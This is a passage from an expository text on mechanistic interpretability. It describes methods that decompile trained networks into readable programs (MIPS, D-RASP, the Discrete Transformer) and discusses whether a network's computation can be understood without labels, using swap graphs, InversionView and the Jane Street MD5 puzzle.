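The network is now a finite-state machine, which a table can describe completely. For addition, the table has 16 rows, one for each combination of four states and four pairs of digits. The last step is to find a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, MIPS can always fall back on listing the cases in which the answer is 1, and if the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries formulas based on their sum. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then searches through formulas of up to six symbols. The core of the addition program, with more helpful variable names than the original's, is:

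```
carry = 0
for s, t in zip(first, second):
    digit = s ^ t ^ carry
    carry = (s + t + carry) > 1
```

The symbol `^` stands for XOR, so `digit` is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, add up to 2 with the carry, so it writes another 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit of the result, 100, or 4. Hardware designers call this a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS found it without any human code to imitate.

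Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on a great deal of human code but was given only a short example of each task and three attempts, while the networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Language models have also become far better at programming since January 2024.

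On the other 30 tasks, the network worked but MIPS failed to extract a correct program. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted it. The networks that tracked which digit was most common stored continuous values, which don't form clusters. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, even though those networks also had only two hidden numbers.

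### RASP, a language for transformers

A transformer's layers work on all positions at once and pass no hidden state along the sequence, so a loop with a carry is a poor template for them. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a language whose operations also work on all positions at once. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates trained transformers into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP.

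A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which give the token and the position number at each place in the sequence. Each variable is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the value. Three operations then do most of the computing.

Select compares positions. For a query position $i$ and a key position $s$, it computes a score

$$\alpha(i, s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

from a variable $v_q$ at the query position and a variable $v_k$ at the key position. The matrix $A$ determines the comparison. If it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is high where the two values are equal. If the ones are just below the diagonal and the variables are positions, the score is high where the key is one place before the query.

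Aggregate completes the work of an attention head by turning the scores into weights with a softmax and using them to average a variable over the sequence so far. This copies the value from one position if its score is much higher than the rest, and takes a plain average if all the scores are equal.

An element-wise operation applies the same function to each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. At the end, a project operation turns the variables into scores for the possible next tokens.

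These operations are enough to find the most frequent letter in a string. Suppose the input is a, b, a with a marker at each end. Averaging the tokens with equal weights gives 2/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for each marker. The program ignores the markers and uses the other shares directly as scores, so it outputs a. MIPS failed on the majority networks, which had a similar task, but continuous values cause no trouble here because averaging is a basic operation of the language.

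### An exact translation that nobody could read

Huang and colleagues first translate the transformer exactly, then look for a readable version. The translation gives each path through the network its own variable. A first-layer head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions, so it becomes four select operations. Its output can carry information about tokens and about positions, which takes two aggregate operations. Each later layer takes all the variables produced so far as inputs.

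One part of the transformer prevents this separation. Before each layer, a step called layer normalisation divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose two paths contribute 6 and 2 and the divisor is 2, so the next layer receives 3 and 1. If an unrelated path raises the divisor to 4, the next layer receives 1.5 and 0.5, although the original paths have not changed. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant could take the divisor's place with almost no effect on the model's answers:

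$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

They prove that if the two sides are exactly equal, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In real models, the two sides are at best approximately equal. They cite work in which researchers fine-tuned trained language models to tolerate a constant divisor with little loss in performance, so the assumption is not unrealistic, but some of their own small models violate it badly.

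The exact program is also enormous, at 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers and four heads per layer. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the initial two become 20, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The four heads add four new variables for every existing one, which multiplies the count by five, and the feed-forward layer doubles it because Huang and colleagues give that layer a separate function for each input. Most of the lines come from the last layer, where each head needs 4 million select operations, one for every pairing of 2,000 variables.

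### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines make no difference to the model's answers. To find the ones that do, Huang and colleagues use trainable gates, much as in edge pruning, except that a closed gate passes on a constant instead of a value from a corrupted prompt. Training also chooses the constant that does the least damage. The software starts with connections between whole heads and layers, so cutting one removes every path that runs through it. It then separates what remains into paths, and finally into individual select operations, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. The same training also finds the best constants for layer normalisation.

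A heavier penalty on open gates gives a shorter but less accurate program. Huang and colleagues try many settings and keep the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The 16,201,616-line program for the most frequent letter shrinks to three lines: average the tokens, convert the shares to scores, and apply the softmax. The 56-line program from a one-layer model trained on the same task shrinks to an equivalent three lines.

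After pruning, an operation may still contain a table of learned numbers or a small neural network. The software tries to replace these with primitives, which are operations from a library that the researchers wrote in advance. The primitives for attention include "same value", "one position earlier" and "all positions equally". Those for feed-forward layers include leaving the input unchanged and hardening it (replacing the largest entry with 1 and all others with 0). The software keeps a primitive if the program still matches the model almost as well as before. If none fits an attention table, the software pushes the table's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, so that a person can see the pattern in a chart.

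People still have to do much of the interpreting. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of project operations and 19 per cent of feed-forward operations. The line counts also leave out the tables. The five-line program for sorting uses a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or more than 22,000 entries. A nine-line program for copying combines three tokens into one variable with at least 4,096 possible values and then compares pairs of such variables, which takes a table of over 16 million entries. The table follows a simple pattern (two tokens have to match), but readers have to find it in the table because the line of code that uses the table doesn't show it.

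The 90 per cent criterion is strict for long answers, because an input counts as a match only if program and model agree at every position that matters. If an answer has 50 tokens and errors are independent, the two must agree on about 99.8 per cent of tokens. But a program can still pass if it gives a different answer on one input in ten, and random test inputs contain few unusual cases. Substituting primitives lowered one published program's match from 92 to 80 per cent, although the average after this step was 95 per cent.

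### Copying, sorting and counting brackets

One of the tasks is to copy a list in which no number appears twice. After a start marker, the numbers 7, 3, 9 and a separator, the model has to write 7, 3, 9 and an end marker. From a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, the method recovered a program that amounts to this:

```
before = token at (my position - 1)
next   = token at the position where before == my token
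output = next, or the end marker if there is none
```

The first line uses a select and an aggregate to copy the preceding token to each position, so the position of 9 now also holds a 3. If the model has already written 7 and 3, the current token is 3, and the second line selects positions whose `before` is 3. Only the position of 9 qualifies, so `next` is 9. A special rule for the separator retrieves the first number in the list. Once the model has written the 9, no number is left to retrieve, and a small constant bonus for the end marker makes the model output that marker.

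The second line describes an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the preceding token at each position. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in language models in 2022. In ordinary text, these heads help the model continue sequences that have occurred before. If a story has mentioned "Ursula Brandt" once, an induction head can raise the score of "Brandt" after the next "Ursula".

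The software produced this program automatically, but its library already contained both comparisons the program needs. The library did not create the pattern, because the learned tables in a version without primitives have the same diagonal lines, though less clean.

The program fails if a number occurs twice, because two positions then match and the head averages their tokens. Huang and colleagues found an extended program for lists in which numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbours cannot. It matches the last two tokens instead of one. In a list of only two symbols in random order, even long stretches can repeat, and none of their models learned to copy such lists beyond the lengths used in training.

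The sorting program writes the numbers in order, rather than swapping items as a textbook routine might. At each step, it gives the most weight to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, and a feed-forward layer reduces the result to a single number. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the program selects the smallest number, 4, at the separator, then writes 9, 10 and 15. If no larger number exists, attention spreads evenly and the same layer turns the blurred result into an end marker.

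A model can even count using averages. One task is to read a string of brackets, nested at most four deep, and state which symbols could come next. Uniform attention gives the model only the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Since there is exactly one start marker, the program can find the depth by subtracting the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets and dividing by the start marker's share. After a start marker and four opening brackets, the depth is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4, so the program rules out another opening bracket. It allows a closing bracket when there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and allows the string to end when the two are equal.

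A program in this form doesn't depend on where in the network each step takes place. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of the most-frequent-letter model, starting from different random weights. After pruning, the copies had seven different circuits, but all ten gave the same program. By contrast, the ten sorting models shared one circuit but gave two different programs.

### Length generalisation

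Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model length-generalises if it still gets at least 90 per cent of the longest inputs right. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets. For each task they looked at the model that coped best with long inputs:

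| | Length-generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Other researchers had already conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a short RASP program. This is plausible because "the previous position" and "the same token" mean the same thing in a list of 150 items as in a list of 10, while rules for particular positions fail beyond the positions they cover. The decompiled programs support the conjecture more directly than test scores do, because they show that the models that generalise often contain such a program.

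However, part of the connection comes from how the test works. A program has to match the model at all lengths up to 150, so it must reproduce any erratic answers the model gives beyond length 50. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. Decompiling the other three still failed completely, so a model can be right nearly every time on familiar lengths without containing anything this method can turn into a short program.

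The retrained copies also include some that length-generalised but were not decompiled, and some that were decompiled without length-generalising. In one task, the model has to find the more common digit in each of three interleaved lists. None of the ten copies trained on this task length-generalised, yet the method decompiled two of them. In the task of copying lists with unique pairs, all ten length-generalised, but the method decompiled seven.

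### Networks built to be readable

Decompilation is easier if the network can only learn things that translate into code. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer for this purpose in *Weights to Code*. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list instead of adding it to a shared vector, so nothing is superposed. An attention head can only copy a number from a single position, and a feed-forward unit takes two numbers and returns one. During training, each choice of input starts as a weighted mixture and gradually narrows to a single item.

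The researchers then identify each part separately. They test whether a head always attends a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For the feed-forward units, they use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the output, substituting each part's formula into the next and simplifying.

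The code before simplification can be surprisingly opaque. One network computes the parity of the current bit $x$ and the previous bit $x'$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its feed-forward unit computes

$$m = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(x' - 0.41) - 0.61$$

and the output is $-0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17x'$. Multiplied out, this is almost exactly $x + x' - 2xx'$, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

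The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, most of which came from the MIPS benchmark. They also closely approximated five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't handle. The benchmark was favourable because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as detecting palindromes.

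Binary addition shows the drawback of this restriction. MIPS recovered a perfect adder, whereas the program from the Discrete Transformer was right only 99 per cent of the time. Long carries may explain the errors. In a sum like 0111 + 0001, the carry has to travel through every digit. A recurrent network passes it along one step at a time, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and Zhang and colleagues note that the Discrete Transformer may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. The same limit applies to any task that pools information from many positions, because a head that copies from one position at a time cannot take an average. The Discrete Transformer therefore cannot produce the three-line program for the most frequent letter.

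The design also influences which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computes $x' + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - x')$. When the researchers removed the feed-forward units, it learned to use an attention head that copies the larger number. In a simulation of a spring, the usual program was $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When they hid the two most recent outputs, the network found $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, which is algebraically equivalent. Scientists can use such restrictions to look for a formula in a particular form. But because the design affects the algorithm, a program from a Discrete Transformer is weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would do on the same task.

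Zhang and colleagues built on Transformer Programs, a similar approach from 2023 by Friedman, Wettig and Chen. Transformer Programs are transformers restricted to discrete choices, typically among a limited set of values, so that software can convert the trained weights into a program by fixed rules. The Discrete Transformer's formulas are more compact and can handle continuous numbers, but fitting them adds a step that can introduce errors.

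### Training a network to decompile other networks

Researchers can also start from the program. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to create about 533,000 pairs of random programs and their weights. They then trained a larger transformer to translate the weights back into code, treating each weight matrix as a word.

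On 1,000 new examples, the decompiler reproduced 26 per cent of the programs exactly, and 73 per cent of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. The gap is partly due to harmless variations, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. But matching the outputs is a weaker kind of success than matching the program, because in a sample of the training data, about 60 per cent of programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5 per cent were duplicates.

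Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their method is far from working on ordinary networks. The weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros arranged in tidy patterns, while trained weights are dense and look unstructured. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Even when its output is correct, they would not call it readable, because a person may need several minutes to understand a program of 5 to 12 lines. Huang and colleagues avoid the mismatch in weights by working directly on conventionally trained transformers.

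### Whether failure means there is no short program

Huang and colleagues regard a failed decompilation as informative. They think a model that doesn't length-generalise probably relies on rough rules that no short program captures, so the method should find none. They have some evidence for this besides the match scores. Most of the models they couldn't decompile still needed many connections after pruning, even when the researchers left layer normalisation unchanged, so the constant divisor was not the only obstacle.

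The results on the bracket tasks are a reason for caution. The method decompiled models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed on the model for depth 3, although that model was right on every test string. A short program for depth 3 exists, because the depth-4 program would work with its limit changed. The depth-3 model may compute the answer another way, or it may use the same algorithm but rely on layer normalisation for one step. We can't tell which from the failure. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program when layer normalisation matters or when a feed-forward layer can't be separated into functions of one input.

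In a similar case, MIPS failed to find a program for a network that reports the largest number seen so far, although the network's hidden state was a single number and could hold little besides the running maximum. The operations available to its formula search did not include taking a maximum, and the search only tried formulas of up to six symbols. A different list of operations might well have produced a one-line program.

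A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Binary addition takes a few lines in Python because a loop can carry a value from one position to the next. RASP has no such loop, and Huang and colleagues' addition model got only half of the answers right even at the lengths it was trained on. For one of the formal languages on which decompilation failed, theorists had shown that a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express the rule. A search for programs in that dialect could therefore never have found a general rule, even though the model was perfect on strings of up to 150 symbols.

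Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to have a short RASP program, because its training data combines grammar, facts and many other things. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for individual tasks, and their main evidence is that such models contain induction heads. They have not yet tried to extract one of these programs.

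## Whether the computation can be understood without knowing what its variables mean

A program extracted from a network comes without helpful variable names. In the binary adder that MIPS recovered, a person chose the name `carry` after reading the code, and the program would run equally well with `v7` instead. A reader could work out from the surrounding lines that `v7` holds the carry. But suppose `v7` came from a network that sorts photographs, and is 1 for some photographs and 0 for others. The code might show exactly how the network uses `v7` without revealing what the photographs where it is 1 have in common.

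### Role, grouping and reference

A reader might know three things about an internal variable. Its role consists of the earlier values that determine it, the later values that depend on it, and the rules connecting them. Its grouping is how it divides the possible inputs, with two inputs in the same group if they give the variable the same value. Its reference is what it stands for in the world.

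Each column of the adder combines two digits and the previous carry. The role of `carry` is to become 1 if at least two of these three are 1, and to feed into the next column. At the first step, when the previous carry is 0, its grouping separates the pair 1, 1 from the other three pairs. Its reference depends on what the numbers count, such as sheep or pounds, but a reader can follow the addition without knowing this.

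In a real network, two inputs rarely give a component exactly the same activations, so researchers need a looser definition of a group. They can group two inputs if the component's activations for them are similar, or if swapping those activations leaves the network's output unchanged. These definitions can produce different groups. In the earlier example about "the man" and "the woman", one activation had very different values for the two phrases because it recorded gender, but swapping those values didn't change the output because no later layer used them.

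Someone who knew the role of every component from the input upwards could calculate all the groupings. In practice, researchers often find a component's grouping by experiment and may never trace the steps that produce it.

### McDermott's renaming test

The concern that a descriptive name can be mistaken for an explanation is older than modern neural networks. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as GOAL and UNDERSTAND. In the central passage, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argued that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

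*Truly Part Of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing the names with arbitrary symbols gives something like G1071(G1072, G1073), which could as easily be about hamburgers. Yudkowsky writes that the English names "don't grow back" once someone deletes them.

Some names, however, can be recovered from the program's behaviour. If we renamed every variable in the adder, a reader could still run it on a few sums, check the 16 rows of its table and convince anyone that it adds. That behaviour justifies the word "adder", while nothing in the other program has any connection with happiness. McDermott's test therefore counts only against labels that depend on something outside the program, not those its behaviour can support.

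The test is also useful for network components. If a researcher had called the previous-token head G0034, they would have had less reason to stop looking before they found its second algorithm, which handles punctuation and line breaks.

### Wentworth's causal diagram

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) applies the renaming test to systems that most people consider easy to read. It starts from a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The same mathematics could describe a person whose room temperature and exercise depend on the season and affect how well they sleep, which affects how much they get done the next day. Replacing the words with random strings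 makes the diagram look far less clear, even though its content is the same.

The argument has four steps:

1. The mathematics of the diagram makes no use of the labels.
2. The same diagram can therefore describe different subjects, so its structure does not determine what its variables refer to.
3. To interpret a system is to connect its internal variables with things in the world.
4. A label does not make that connection. Checking that a node called "tree" responds reliably to trees is the same job as checking an unlabelled neuron.

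Wentworth concludes that logic and probability have no advantage over neural networks here. Neural networks may even be safer to work with, because their parts have no labels that could make people think they know more than they do.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the warning in the fourth is fair. People can reasonably disagree with the third, because it treats interpretability as entirely a matter of knowing what the variables refer to. Some questions about the diagram can be answered without labels. With the variables renamed $x_1$ to $x_5$, a reader can still see that $x_2$ influences $x_5$ only through $x_4$, so holding $x_4$ fixed would completely block the influence of $x_2$ on $x_5$.

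In a review beneath Wentworth's essay, Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and only 5 with a probabilistic program, he considers the smaller system obviously easier to interpret. But if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, he thinks neither system is interpretable, so the difference hardly matters. Another commenter expected that flexible probabilistic programs would usually need about as many parameters as neural networks, unless someone already understood the process well or the data were too noisy to support more than a simple model.

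Byrnes' reply is about role. Among 5 variables there are 10 pairs that might interact, which a person can check one by one, and among 5,000 there are about 12.5 million. But a reader who has followed all 10 pairs still can't tell whether $x_3$ is rain or exercise. So Byrnes can be right that small systems are easier to understand, and Wentworth can be right that smallness doesn't supply the missing labels. (Whether anyone could read the programs inside a large model is a separate question.)

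### When labels are wrong

A designer may know what a variable is supposed to mean and still be wrong about what it means after training. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A programmer writes a simulation of quantum chemistry, then has a search procedure look for a starting state that makes the simulation reproduce some observations of the world. The search may find a state that contains a computer running a more efficient prediction method. The variables would still be labeled as the positions of electrons, but the arrangement of those electrons would be unrelated to the location of real diamonds, so the programmer couldn't find the diamonds by looking at the state.

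The essay makes an exception for convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same detector at every position. Training can't repurpose that part of the structure, because the network can only express solutions that treat all positions alike. This guarantee covers only the detector's role, since the design ensures that it works the same way everywhere in the image but doesn't determine whether it detects trees.

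There is some evidence that names help readers understand programs, although the readers tested were language models. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes tests in which researchers replaced the names in computer programs without changing their structure or behaviour. In one example, a model summarised the purpose of the original program but could only describe the renamed version line by line. Models also got worse at predicting a program's output, which in principle depends only on its structure.

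A wrong variable name may be worse than no name. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that plausible but incorrect names persist when the model reconstructs obscured code. It also cites an earlier finding that misleading names harmed older code-reading models more than random strings did. Researchers who use a language model to explain a decompiled component might get a better answer if they leave a variable as `v7` when they are unsure what it means.

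### The case for structure alone

The opposite case is that role and grouping are enough for understanding a computation:

1. A network's output depends on its input and its weights, and never on the names people give to its parts.
2. A component's grouping determines which value it takes on any input, and its role determines what difference that value makes.
3. Role and grouping therefore settle what the component contributes on every input. Someone who knows both can predict the component, find mistakes in it, or write code to replace it.
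4. Someone who can do all of this understands the computation.

The second step is difficult in practice because a person needs a short description of a grouping to use it on new inputs. If the inputs are numbers, the description might be "the last digit of b". If they are photographs, the only short description may be "has a tree in it", which already connects the variable with the world. Without such a description, the person has only a list of photographs and must run the network to find out where a new one belongs.

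Whether the fourth step holds depends partly on what "understands" means. Wentworth would presumably reject it for the photograph sorter. It is more convincing for the adder, whose description leaves little unexplained except what the numbers count.

#### Finding b mod 10 by swapping inputs

Input swap graphs, a technique from 2023, recover how a component groups inputs without requiring a proposed algorithm. The experimenter performs an interchange intervention on the component for every pair of inputs in a chosen set, connects the inputs that can be swapped without changing the output, and looks for clusters.

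Suppose a processor takes two numbers, a and b. The experimenter can see its inputs and outputs but not its program, and can feed one component separately. Each row below is one input to the processor as a whole, and each column is the input that the component receives instead:

| Main input (a, b) | 12, 30 | 8, 20 | 23, 11 | 5, 41 | 40, 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30 | **12** | 12 | 13 | 13 | 19 |
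| 8, 20 | 8 | **8** | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 23, 11 | 23 | 23 | **24** | 24 | 30 |
| 5, 41 | 5 | 5 | 6 | **6** | 12 |
| 40, 57 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 | **47** |

The bold entries are the ordinary outputs. The first two columns are identical, and so are the next two, so the inputs form three clusters. The values of b are 30 and 20 in one cluster, 11 and 41 in another, and 57 in the last. Values in the same cluster share a last digit, which suggests that the component carries b mod 10. This matches the hidden program, which was `a + b % 10`.

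Five inputs aren't enough to distinguish the last digit of b from b mod 5, because both would produce the same clusters. Adding an input with b = 36 can distinguish them, because 36 and 11 have the same remainder after division by 5 but different last digits. If exchanging them changes the output, b mod 5 is wrong.

The grouping also doesn't show how the component stores its value. If the component held three times the last digit and a later step divided by three, the table would be the same. A programmer replacing the whole calculation could ignore this, but one replacing only the component would need to know the form in which the next step takes the value.

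The method can miss distinctions a component makes when they don't affect the output. If a component holds a + b but the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even, sums of 3 and 5 end up in the same cluster. If the program multiplies a by b and a is 0, replacing one value of b with another doesn't change the output. Clusters are easiest to trust when the output carries a lot of information and the variable has few possible values. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 100 inputs need 10,000 runs.

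#### Groups inside language models

Another test of swap graphs used GPT-2 Small and a name-completion task, in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. For one late attention head, the inputs clustered by the name the model should produce. This agreed with what earlier researchers had found by more laborious methods.

In another model of the same size, the clusters for one head matched neither the order of the names nor the names themselves, the two properties the experimenter expected. Reading the sentences showed that one cluster had male subjects and the other had female ones. The task gives a model no obvious reason to use gender, so a top-down search would probably not have included it. The swaps separated the two groups without any labels, but a person had to know which names are usually male to recognise what the groups were. Without that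 knowledge, the best available description would have been two lists of names.

The results were weaker in larger models. Many graphs didn't separate into clean clusters, and many clusters didn't match any property the experimenter could name. A component may carry several variables at once, or a variable that doesn't match any simple property of the sentence.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, find groups by comparing activations instead of outputs. For a given activation $z$, they define its information content as the set of inputs $x$ whose activation $f(x)$ is close to it:

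$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

$D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a cut-off. Since nobody can list all possible texts, they train a second network to generate inputs that are likely to belong to the set, then run the original network on each input to check that it belongs.

One test used a small transformer that counts letters. Its input is a string of letters, a bar, the letter to count and a colon, and it should output how many times that letter occurs before the bar. In one example, the letter was g, which occurred three times. Before the first feed-forward layer, inputs with three or four g's had activations similar to the example's. After that layer, only inputs with three g's did. In the next layer, the activation at the colon still distinguished the counts but largely stopped distinguishing the letters, so inputs that counted c's or m's were now as close to the example as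 those that counted g's.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues confirmed the path of the count by patching activations. They also applied their method to the attention head in GPT-2 Small whose inputs swap graphs had grouped by name, and found that the generated sentences all shared the same recipient. The agreement is reassuring because their method compares activations, while swap graphs compare effects on the output.

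The cut-off is a weak point because the team adjusted it until the generated inputs suggested a coherent concept. The groups therefore depend partly on human ideas, although the method is meant to find them from the network itself. This matters little for counting letters, where the answer is easy to check, but could matter more for a vague property of ordinary text.

#### The round trip

Another proposal compares whole programs instead of examining variables one at a time. *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) describes a programming language whose programs compile into neural networks. A programmer writes a program, compiles it and trains some of the numbers in the resulting network. Software then writes a trained number back into the source code. The round trip succeeds if the new source compiles to a network with the same outputs as the trained one.

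The check does not depend on what any variable means. Renaming every variable in the source would not change the compiled outputs, so Wentworth's point about labels does not affect the check. If this worked for networks in general, researchers would have a program they could reason about and a test showing that the program does what the network does.

So far the demonstration is tiny. Leonhart trained a network to sort 24 words into three classes by comparing each word's vector $x$ with three trained vectors, $p_1$ to $p_3$, called prototypes. The score for the first class is

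$$\mathrm{AND}\big(w \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, p_1),\ \mathrm{NOT}(w \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, p_2)),\ \mathrm{NOT}(w \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, p_3))\big)$$

so a word scores well if it resembles its own class's prototype and not the others. AND and NOT are smooth versions of the logical operations, so that training can adjust the numbers inside them. The only trained number that went back into the source was $w$, which rose from 1 to about 1.43. After recompiling, the scores differed from the trained network's by at most about two ten-millionths. This worked in both of the two training runs.

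The network didn't need $w$, since it still classified every word correctly with $w$ fixed at 1. With the prototypes fixed at random values and only $w$ trained, accuracy stayed at 33 per cent, which is chance. All the useful learning was in the prototypes, which remained vectors of several hundred numbers each that the recompiled program took as inputs. Leonhart reports the ablation and presents the result as a check of the round trip, not as evidence that $w$ was necessary.

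More generally, a program with every weight written into its source as a number would pass the round-trip check perfectly and explain nothing. The exact RASP translation of a four-layer transformer was equivalent to the network (under the assumption about layer normalisation), but it had more than 16 million lines and wasn't readable. An equivalent program is a correct description of the network, but its readability depends on how short and familiar its steps are. Sutra also starts with a program whose structure doesn't change during training. Recovering a program from an ordinary network is much harder, because the program's structure is unknown.

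### Recognising MD5 in a network without labels

The trading firm Jane Street published the complete weights of a neural network as a puzzle, without explaining what it did. The network returned 0 for nearly every text. It is a good test of how far someone can get without labels, but it isn't evidence about what training produces, because people built it by hand. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows one solver, a university student called Alex.

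Alex began with the last two layers, where the weights were whole numbers in a regular pattern. For each of 16 bytes they computed

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-t+1)$$

where $v$ is a value from the layer before and $t$ is a fixed target. If $t$ is 100, then $v = 100$ gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, while $v = 101$ gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and so does every other whole number. The last layer added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the total was positive only if all 16 bytes matched their targets. Alex could work out this role from the weights alone.

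The rest of the network was much harder. Alex merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated each other, which reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing what the network computed. Alex then turned the network into a logic problem and ran a solver for a day, which left 20,000 variables. The result described the network exactly, but it was still so large that Alex couldn't say what the network did, as Byrnes' reply would predict.

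Alex reasoned that the designer had made the puzzle to be solvable but resistant to automated search, which suggested a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times, and Alex learned from ChatGPT that many hash functions work in 32 blocks. (A hash function turns a text into a short string of bytes from which the text is hard to recover.) Alex then ran several common hash functions on the same text as the network, and only MD5's output matched the network's second-to-last layer.

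After that, everything else became easier to label. Alex ran an ordinary implementation of MD5 on an input, recorded the values of its variables, and searched the network for neurons with the same sequence of values. Some ranges of neurons matched MD5's variables exactly, and others held intermediate results. These variables belong to a published procedure and don't refer to anything in the world, so knowing the procedure is enough to understand them.

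The label "MD5" turned out to be slightly wrong, because the network's output didn't match MD5's for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits as a series of bytes. A 48-character text has 384 bits, which MD5 stores as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead. Alex spent two days on this, hoping it was the key to the puzzle, and then learned the designers hadn't known about the error.

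That discovery bears on Wentworth's fourth step, that a label doesn't help in checking what a variable does. The label "MD5" helped a great deal, because MD5 has an exact definition that could be compared with the network, step by step, on any text. "Tree" has no comparable definition that specifies what a neuron should do with a bonsai or a painting of a forest. A label for a known algorithm can also be wrong, but the error is much easier to find.

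Identifying the algorithm as MD5 still didn't give Alex the answer. The 16 target bytes were the hash of some text, and Alex had to guess texts until one produced those bytes. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lower-case English words. Alex tried a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, then used a longer list and found "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. This search required knowledge of English vocabulary that the weights didn't contain.

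*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes a much quicker solution. Its program reads the 16 target bytes from the last two layers and tests likely phrases, without analysing the other 2,719 layers. The first phrase on its list was correct, unsurprisingly, because the list came from Sutton's essay. The shortcut also depends on knowing that the skipped layers together compute MD5, since the 16 bytes would otherwise have been useless. It doesn't require knowing what any individual neuron in those layers does.

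A trained network would contain fewer clues. Its weights wouldn't be whole numbers, its algorithms might run across several heads, and guessing what a designer found interesting wouldn't help. It might also contain a procedure that nobody has published, which a reader couldn't recognise.

### One program for rain and sleep

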